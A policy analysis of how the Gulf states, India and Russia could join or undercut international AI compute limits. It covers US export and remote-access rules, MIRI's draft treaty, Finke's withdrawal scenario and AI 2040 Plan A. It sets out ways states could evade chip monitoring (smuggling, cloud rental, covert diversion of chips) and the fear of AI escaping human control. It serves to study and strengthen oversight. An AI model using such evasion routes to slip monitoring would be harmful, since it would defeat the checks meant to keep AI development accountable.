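# How the Gulf states, India and Russia could join or undercut international limits on AI compute

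## What a compute regime is and why outside states matter to it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centres. A compute regime is any set of rules, made by treaty or export control, on who may hold AI chips and what they may do with them. The United States already operates one through its controls on chip exports. A second, in which the United States and China would limit and monitor the largest training runs, exists only as a proposal from researchers who fear that a powerful enough AI system could escape human control.

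Both depend on countries that do not lead in AI. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India and Russia are some way behind the two leaders, but each could acquire chips, host them or offer its territory to foreign developers. Such a state is a swing actor, meaning that its choice to join, stay out or host foreign developers could decide whether a regime holds. A non-party is a state that has not signed a given agreement. A haven is a state where people are allowed to train AI systems that a regime forbids elsewhere.

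### Why chips are the point of control

Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and know-how travels with people. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1 was released (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Chips are physical objects, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) names three properties that make them easier to govern. A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can withhold chips from a buyer. The size of a run can be counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a rule can refer to it.

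Very few companies design or make AI chips. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These firms do not manufacture their own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines (which print very fine circuits with light) that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that the processors need, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. They assess only technical feasibility,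 not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that a buyer state would raise.

None of these firms is based in the Gulf, India or Russia. China has the only potential rival supply chain, and it is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A state that the United States refuses to supply could ask China for chips, but Chinese companies want those chips too.

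Cost further limits who can build large compute clusters. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on them in 2026, by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, and companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

Compute limits weaken as algorithms improve. Better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability roughly every eight months, according to the estimate Egan uses. The most advanced systems keep needing more chips, but matching an existing capability takes fewer. If the trend held for four years, a training run that takes 64,000 chips today would take 1,000. To keep a particular capability out of reach, a regime would have to lower its limit again and again, and each time more countries could break it.

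### How long a training run takes

A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run is banned, or needs approval and monitoring. How much a threshold constrains someone depends on how fast their chips can reach it:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the training program achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Chip speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which does about 10^15 operations a second.

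Take 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they do 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes them 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15), or about 1.56 million seconds, which is 18 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and takes about five years. (These are the two thresholds in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known as MIRI.)

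The table below repeats the calculation for larger clusters, again at 40 per cent. The last column is ten times the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | about 500 years |
| 750 | 9 hours | 39 days | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9½ months |
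| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The row for 10,000 chips is roughly where outside detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 750 chips would draw under one megawatt and could finish a 10^24 run in under six weeks. At a threshold that low, the other parties would need the host government's help to find such a cluster.

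### The regime that exists and the one that does not

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has revised the controls repeatedly. Sellers must get a US government export licence before shipping listed chips to certain countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to most of the world, but the government never enforced it. The current version of the controls, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Diversion means that chips,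 or the use of them, pass to a buyer who was not allowed to have them.

The larger change concerns remote access, in which someone uses chips in another country over the internet. Until November the rules on this were unsettled, and a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 might still rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop people getting round the controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard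 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites a calculation by TechCrunch.

The duty also applies after the sale, so a foreign data centre that later starts renting to a restricted customer above the limit must seek authorisation for hardware it already owns, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Whether American law allows this is open to argument. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it had asked Congress for a statute to change that.

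Export controls of this kind determine who gets chips. They do not limit what an American company may train at home, and other governments had no say in them. An agreement with training thresholds would bind the countries that wrote it, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. The devices best suited to verifying a treaty, such as meters built into the chip, are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips carry them.

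### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The September meeting set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

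US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

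The Shenzhen meeting added one understanding between the two presidents. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting contains this, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump told a reporter that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026), but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The remote-access rule came into force on the day the two presidents met, over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries.

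None of this limits training runs or provides for chip counts or inspections. The talks may grow into something larger, and an incident channel is a plausible first step, but at the end of 2026 the US and China have no compute agreement that a third country could join. For now, a swing actor can accept or refuse only the American licensing system.

### Who holds the world's AI compute

The best current estimate of how AI compute is divided by country is Epoch AI's, published on 27 October 2026 and based on customs records and domestic production figures. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18 per cent or so is in the rest of the world, including the Gulf, India, Russia, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia, and the headline figures do not break it down further.

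Other counts differ because they measure different things. An earlier Epoch AI measure counted known clusters by location. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counted chips by the purchaser's nationality and left out smuggled chips, while a companion estimate covered the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the electrical capacity of identified AI data centres, including those expected by 2030. The outlier is a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government institute, cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). It ranks China first, using its own category, "intelligent computing capacity".

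| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by country of arrival | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Known clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five firms only) | just over 5% | up to 24%, other US firms included |
| Power of AI data centres | expected for 2030 | 73% | 5% | 22% |
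| "Intelligent computing capacity" | cited in 2025 | 31% | 39% | 30% |

Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The gap between those figures is almost 8% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide.

In the data centre figures, Britain ranks third for 2030 with 1.4 gigawatts, just under 3 per cent of the total, so the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India and Russia each have less. But the dataset must count little of the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi. It seems reasonable to guess that each of the five now has a few per cent at most, with Russia probably lowest because US rules bar it from buying the chips legally.

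A few per cent of the world's AI chips is enough for very large training runs. One per cent is about 171,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days if they were all linked and ran at 40 per cent utilisation. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 39 days on 750 chips, less than a two-hundredth of one per cent of the world's stock. A swing actor with a small share can therefore matter a great deal, provided that the chips are in one place and the government has some say over them. The second condition often fails, because many clusters are available over the cloud, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. An American company might own chips in Abu Dhabi and rent them to a customer in Singapore, and three governments could then claim an interest in the same training run.

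### What "joining" can mean

Joining a compute regime involves at least five decisions, and a government can make some without the others.

- It can sign a treaty, which would oblige it to apply the training threshold on its own territory. At present there is nothing to sign.
- It can accept conditions on the chips it buys. This takes no treaty. Under the November rule, shipments to the UAE need a licence unless the only parties are preapproved ones, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
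- It can admit inspectors. In the strictest version that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, inspectors have continuing physical access, and cameras and power meters record what the machines do. This is the most intrusive of the five for a state that regards its data centres as a national security matter.
- It can police re-exports and remote access, which means customs officers who check where servers go and data centres that know who their customers are. Malaysia shows what happens otherwise: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI reads as consistent with large-scale smuggling.
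- It can refuse to host training that other countries have banned, including by foreign developers who arrive with their own money and chips. A state with almost no compute of its own could still make this promise, or break it.

American pressure applies mainly to the second and the fourth. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. It has less leverage over states that buy no American chips, such as Russia.

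Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that only one, MIRI's, restricts cloud access for non-parties. Under the other seven, a country could stay outside the treaty and rent chips from a member instead of buying them, unless another clause applied to the customer.

If members track every new chip from the factory, the only chips left to find are those that already existed when the agreement began. Member states would declare most of those when they join. But a state that bought heavily beforehand and then declined to sign would declare nothing, and inspectors would have no right to see its chips.

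## MIRI's draft agreement: supervised chips for members, none for outsiders

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft of a compute treaty with fifteen articles and commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the team defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which could take decades. The team accepts that governments lack the political will to sign today and offers the text as a goal to work towards.

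The United States and China would found the agreement and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues think the other countries' participation is essential. They argue that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up within six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country would catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

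### The limits

The draft agreement would bar members from training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Governments cannot take back the many powerful models that anyone can already download, but they could stop people from changing them much.

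These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the compute the ban allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and they call their numbers guesses.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. MIRI estimates that they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. The times in the previous section's table are about two and a half times as long, because MIRI assumes 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format in which an H100 runs twice as fast.

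The training ban would also bind the United States and China, and in that respect it is fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five states keep their weapons. But members could keep running their existing models, so American and Chinese companies could still sell access to systems trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, while an Emirati or Indian company could not train a comparable one as long as the limits lasted.

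### Who decides

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though they could admit others. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips and monitor training. Other countries could suggest amendments but would have no vote, and an amendment would bind everyone as soon as the council agreed on it. In exchange for this control, the council's members would pay the agency's regular budget.

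A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same thresholds but a very different structure. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Every member would pay and would vote on policy and the budget. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold one of 15 council seats, which guarantees Russia a seat. Members would elect the other ten for two-year terms, so India or a Gulf state could win one. Most decisions would need only a majority.

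The November version suits the United States and China, while the other version suits almost everyone else. Scher and colleagues leave some room for bargaining, since they take no position on who should eventually sit on the council and expect powerful states to join only if joining serves their security and economic interests.

### What a member accepts and receives

Article IV would probably be the hardest for an ambitious latecomer to accept. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a member must show the agency its code and data. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must then be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. An American or Chinese official could therefore stop a university in Bengaluru from training a mid-sized model.

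Article X adds that the agency must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. In the companion draft, the agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. A run may go ahead if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days.

Article V gives each member 120 days to find its clusters, gather them in declared sites and register every chip. Members must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but someone with a few dozen chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, because finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take about two years, according to an appendix to the same report.

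Under Article VII, inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor each site continuously, and the operator would have to switch off any chips that the agency could not verify. Military and intelligence sites could get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would also have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a "challenge inspection", up to 20 times a year. Both council members would have to approve each inspection, so the United States and China are the only members that could block one on their own territory.

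In return, members can buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. But the council must agree to each transfer of chipmaking equipment, because a state could build a factory as a member and then leave.

MIRI recommends the other inducements in a follow-up post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (November 2025). Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The founders would do much of the early monitoring, the most expensive part, before smaller states joined. The treaty text does not require any of this, so a prospective member would have to negotiate for it.

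### What an outsider loses

Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. Members would also need the agency's permission to sell outsiders ordinary advanced chips, which the draft defines as any made on a 28-nanometre or newer process. These include the processors in most phones and computers, so a country with few AI chips might fear this second restriction more than the first.

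The cloud rules in Article VI are looser than its other provisions, although Koopmanschap and Barten credit only MIRI's proposal with restricting outsiders' cloud access. Under the notes to the article, an outsider could still rent chips in a member state, subject to the agency's monitoring. The notes mention a ban on renting as a further step. Without that ban, supervised compute would not be reserved for members, since an outsider could rent supervised chips and use its own for whatever it liked.

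Article VIII bars members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, or supplying chips for it. The wording is broad enough to cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. In its follow-up post, MIRI says researchers who move to a country outside the agreement to do such work should know that they risk arrest. It also recommends import bans on AI services developed outside the coalition. A Gulf state that stayed out could therefore lose foreign engineers and customers as well as chips.

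If an outsider continued anyway, Article XII sets out escalating responses. Outside emergencies, members would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. They would have to limit harm to civilians, publish their reasons and stop once the threat had ended. They could not use the action as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. MIRI notes that no member has to enforce the ban on outsiders, but every member must help or at least not obstruct enforcement.

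Two details add to this threat. The definitions in Article II treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build ASI, so a non-party that repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run would count as making one. The council reviews the use of force only afterwards and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

### What happens to a state that leaves

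A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it must either move its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to a foreign site the council approves or make them permanently inoperable. Once it has left, members may still act against it under Article XII.

The nuclear treaty has nothing like this. Ford notes in the journal Fletcher Forum that a 2009 Security Council resolution only "encouraged" suppliers to seek the return of nuclear items from a state that withdraws. Members have never settled whether North Korea's 2003 withdrawal was valid, and at their conferences officials kept its name plate behind the chair's desk instead of displaying it.

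MIRI's rule would make it hard for a country to join, collect chips and then leave. It would also make joining riskier for countries that already have many chips, because a government that brought in 100,000 and later withdrew would leave with none.

### Why MIRI expects nearly everyone to join

Scher and colleagues predict that a coalition with the United States and China would probably attract "nearly all other states", including reluctant ones, because of the two countries' geopolitical weight and lead in AI. They also expect other governments to sign as they come to understand the risks. The coalition would offer security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where those were not enough. In a separate post, co-author Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and gives examples of former enemies who united against an urgent common threat.

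It helps to write the forecast as a condition. A state joins if

value of supervised chips + trade + safety > value of unrestricted training with whatever chips it can get

Supervised chips are worth most to a country that wants to run AI services and has no plans to train large models. MIRI's best argument that countries would join is that most of those with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. The value of staying out depends on how many chips a country already has and whether anyone would still sell it more.

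Safety is harder to treat as a benefit of joining, because a state that stays out is still safer when everyone else stops. Only the extra safety from its own membership should count. Leaders who are convinced that a large training run could kill everyone have a good reason not to start one. They have less reason to let foreign inspectors in, except that other governments may not keep to the limits without proof that everyone is complying. MIRI's forecast therefore assumes that the US and China will sign and that leaders in many capitals will be frightened enough to give up some sovereignty.

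Countries with almost no chips can meet the condition most easily because they have little to give up. Countries with a large stock of chips and a supplier outside the coalition could do the most damage, and they would find the condition hardest to meet.

### The harm outsiders could do

MIRI lists many ways non-parties could weaken the agreement without building ASI. The table pairs the main ones with MIRI's responses.

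| What a non-party could do | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|
| Race to build ASI, and tempt members to abandon the limits and race too | Deny it chips, watch it, then escalate from sanctions to disruption |
| Make members pay to monitor it, which discourages small countries from joining | Founders carry the early costs |
| Host research that a member has secretly moved abroad | Ban members from assisting it; protect whistleblowers |
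| Attract the few researchers who can advance the field | Threaten arrest; pay former AI developers to do safer work |
| Improve chips and algorithms until small clusters become dangerous | Lower the thresholds, at once if necessary |
| Undercut firms that bear the cost of compliance, which then lobby against joining | Ban imports of its AI services |

Most of these replies work by restricting the supply of chips. MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right, since few firms make the essential parts. A country that starts with no chips and cannot buy any will not train a frontier model, so the doubts are about countries that already have some.

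### How well the replies hold up

MIRI argues that outsiders' existing stocks will shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. This is true, but the process is slow. The report puts the useful life of an AI chip at a few years, and by its figures 1,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP, the ban's threshold, in under 12 days. At that rate, a non-party with 1,000 chips could finish about 30 banned runs in the first year, and one with 10,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, in about four months.

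MIRI says it is "vital" for countries with very large numbers of chips to join. But under its plan, the United States and China would spend several stages building trust and negotiating before the full limits apply. Any government that expected to be cut off could use that time to buy chips.

Better algorithms would also offset the loss of hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate the gain at a factor of three each year, close to Egan's rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider loses a quarter of its chips every year. After three years it would have 42 per cent of them left, but its algorithms would be 27 times as efficient, so the remaining chips could train models that would once have needed 11 times its original compute. At that rate of chip loss, even algorithmic progress of about a third a year would be enough to make up for the lost hardware.

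If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, one that takes 10^24 FLOP now would drop below the reporting threshold in a little over four years. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone else has already reached, as a lagging non-party would be trying to do. At 60× per year, the same drop would take under 14 months.

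Neither rate would carry over unchanged under the agreement. Thousands of researchers produced this progress by publishing freely, and Article VIII would forbid most of that. An outsider would have to rely on its own scientists and whatever had leaked. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That could be right if the research ban held, so the claim depends on the ban at least as much as on the chip controls.

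Sanctions are a weaker threat to a state already under them, as Russia has been under Western sanctions since 2014. Russia could also veto any appeal to the Security Council. In its follow-up post, MIRI calls North Korea a good example of how the world can deal with a country that seeks dangerous technology, but the treaty report's commentary on Article XV concedes that sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

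MIRI's plan has an advantage over nuclear controls because North Korea could produce its own plutonium, while no sanctioned country other than China is close to making its own advanced AI chips. If China joined and stopped selling chips to outsiders, they would be short of chips and further sanctions would hardly matter. If China joined but enforced the rules loosely, neither the sales ban nor further sanctions would have much effect.

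MIRI's precedents for using force as a last resort include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reported as a joint American and Israeli operation, and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. But Russia and India, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine any coalition bombing a data centre in either country over a training run that might not be dangerous.

### Finke's scenario: capable states stay out

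In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes the outcome MIRI hopes to avoid, in which NATO members and China sign a training limit like MIRI's but some states outside it have much less, though not negligible, ability to develop frontier AI. He considers it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, and uses the pessimistic case to show that an agreement could survive it. None of the five swing actors belongs to NATO, so read literally, his scenario leaves them all out. It also leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose absence would wreck the chip controls, so it is best read as a test of the exit rules.

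Finke also assumes that signatories cannot shut down each other's chips and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He then asks how much notice a country should have to give before withdrawing, and works it out from the non-party's side:

1. A non-party that was far behind gets enough chips for a run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them.
2. The signatories need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead.
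3. The limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but the fastest frontier site built so far took about four.
4. The notice period should therefore be four months.

That is fairly short. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had notice periods that short or shorter.

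The figure depends on a high limit. At MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, a non-party would need only 1,000 chips drawing around a megawatt, not a gigawatt site. Finke warns that build times could fall if the agreement restricts smaller data centres. Under MIRI's threshold, signatories would lose almost all the warning that construction time gives them.

The two proposals also differ on what members should do when an outsider catches up. Finke would let members leave quickly and resume training. He thinks governments are more willing to sign an agreement with a plausible way out. MIRI would keep members in the agreement for a year and take their chips when they leave, so their only quick response is to stop the outsider. MIRI's approach makes sense if any ASI would be fatal, whoever builds it. A government that fears falling behind more than it fears extinction would prefer Finke's terms.

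### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a target

MIRI says that adherence to its agreement would ideally at least match that of the NPT, which has 191 parties. In 1963, the US Defense Department predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni 2021). There are nine today, and most observers credit the NPT with a pivotal role in limiting the number.

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea withdrew. States that refuse to give up a weapon tend to be the ones that want it, so high membership is weak evidence that a treaty restrains the states that matter most. The world has survived a few extra nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues hold that a single artificial superintelligence (ASI) built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear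 exchange. By that standard, an AI agreement with the NPT's record would have failed four times, unless the outsiders had too few chips to build ASI.

The NPT entered into force in 1970, but China and France did not join until 1992. MIRI estimates that the next country could catch up in a couple of years, so MIRI's proposed agreement would have far less time to add members.

The nonproliferation model is not secure either. Chevreuil (2026) reports that the second Trump administration's approach to nonproliferation has revived debate about "friendly proliferation", or accepting nuclear weapons in the hands of allies. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, discussed the idea before he took office but has since said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation. A government that accepted nuclear weapons in its allies' hands might also exempt those allies from limits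 on chips.

Taiwan offers a useful precedent for states that will not sign. It is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same for Taiwan's chip industry. A swing actor might likewise allow inspectors into its largest data centres without signing the AI agreement, if it could still buy chips. But the draft reserves the presumption of approval for members.

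## AI 2040: Plan A and data centres in third countries

MIRI's agreement would halt large training runs until superintelligence can be made safe. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a competing plan published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let AI development continue more slowly under joint American and Chinese supervision. The group of forecasters is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who became known for AI 2027, an earlier scenario about a fast race to superintelligence. The plan describes, year by year, how the group would like the years to 2040 to go. In this scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

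The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country acts as the group thinks it really would, including by obstructing American plans when that serves its interests. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, explains this convention in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario's portrayal of other governments is therefore meant to be realistic, so it is fair to test it.

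### How the slowdown would work

In the story, the US government decides in the late 2020s that it cannot slow down alone, because China would carry on. It proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Alexander's post together give this sequence:

1. Each country publicly declares its compute, and the whole world pauses new training runs. Existing models keep running.
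2. The two governments move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres ("whitesites") that the other side can audit. Auditors in the chip factories check that new chips go there too.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes. Companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, a rule the authors call "Total Research Transparency". They should not publish the weights of frontier models, the files that anyone would need to run a copy.
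4. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems for safety research. Superintelligence comes only after that.

*AI 2040: Plan A* prefers this to a full stop because it doubts that any treaty would last. The START nuclear treaties fell apart after about thirty years, and the paper would rather have AI development resume under supervision than in a sudden race after a collapse. Hidden chips and cheaper training also become more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's individual authors put the chance of the plan happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent.

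### Finding 98.5 per cent of the chips

Everything after the first step depends on knowing where the chips are. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve themselves very rapidly, and the deal is meant to achieve its aims before then.

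It is unclear what the 1.5 per cent is a share of, because Alexander starts with all existing chips and then applies the figure to China's. The plan's supplement on covert projects, in a passage a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, uses the world's AI compute as the base. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of that compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. China has about a tenth of the world's compute today, so 1.5 per cent of its chips would be about 0.15 per cent of the world total, and the top of the supplement's range would be about 14 per cent of China's chips. The supplement's version is more cautious and the better one to use.

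Customer records also don't show where smuggled chips go after the first sale. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about 1.7 per cent of the world's stock. The stock is growing fast, so those chips would be a much smaller share by the time of the deal. The total smuggled share would then depend mostly on how well governments stop smuggling in the last year or two before the deal.

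The monitoring equipment does not exist yet. Alexander says it would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman points out that the project's own assessment is less optimistic, listing core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The scenario still goes from prototypes to inspections covering about 99 per cent of the world's compute in roughly three years.

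### The terms for everyone else

In Astral Codex Ten's account, the deal begins with the United States and China, which later bring in all other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The observers agree to follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI produces. MIRI's draft includes both inducements for members and penalties for outsiders, but the bargain Astral Codex Ten describes contains only inducements.

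AI 2040: Plan A illustrates day-to-day regulation with an example set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI systems that keep learning after release, and because research is public, companies and non-profits around the world notice quickly. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Each country's regulators then work out the details for their own firms. Other governments can see what is happening but take no part in the decision.

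Joining would have drawbacks that the list of benefits leaves out. Countries that now download open models and run them on their own servers would get no new frontier models to download. This would matter most to governments that have paid for sovereign compute, meaning chips they own or control. Their citizens and companies would rely on monitored data centres instead. The critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the monitoring as optical taps that would let governments read what goes in and out of the models. Plan A would allow some AI use without storing customers' queries, but only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, less than 1 per cent of today's stock. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work acceptably without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. If so, a state such as India could try to negotiate looser terms on both.

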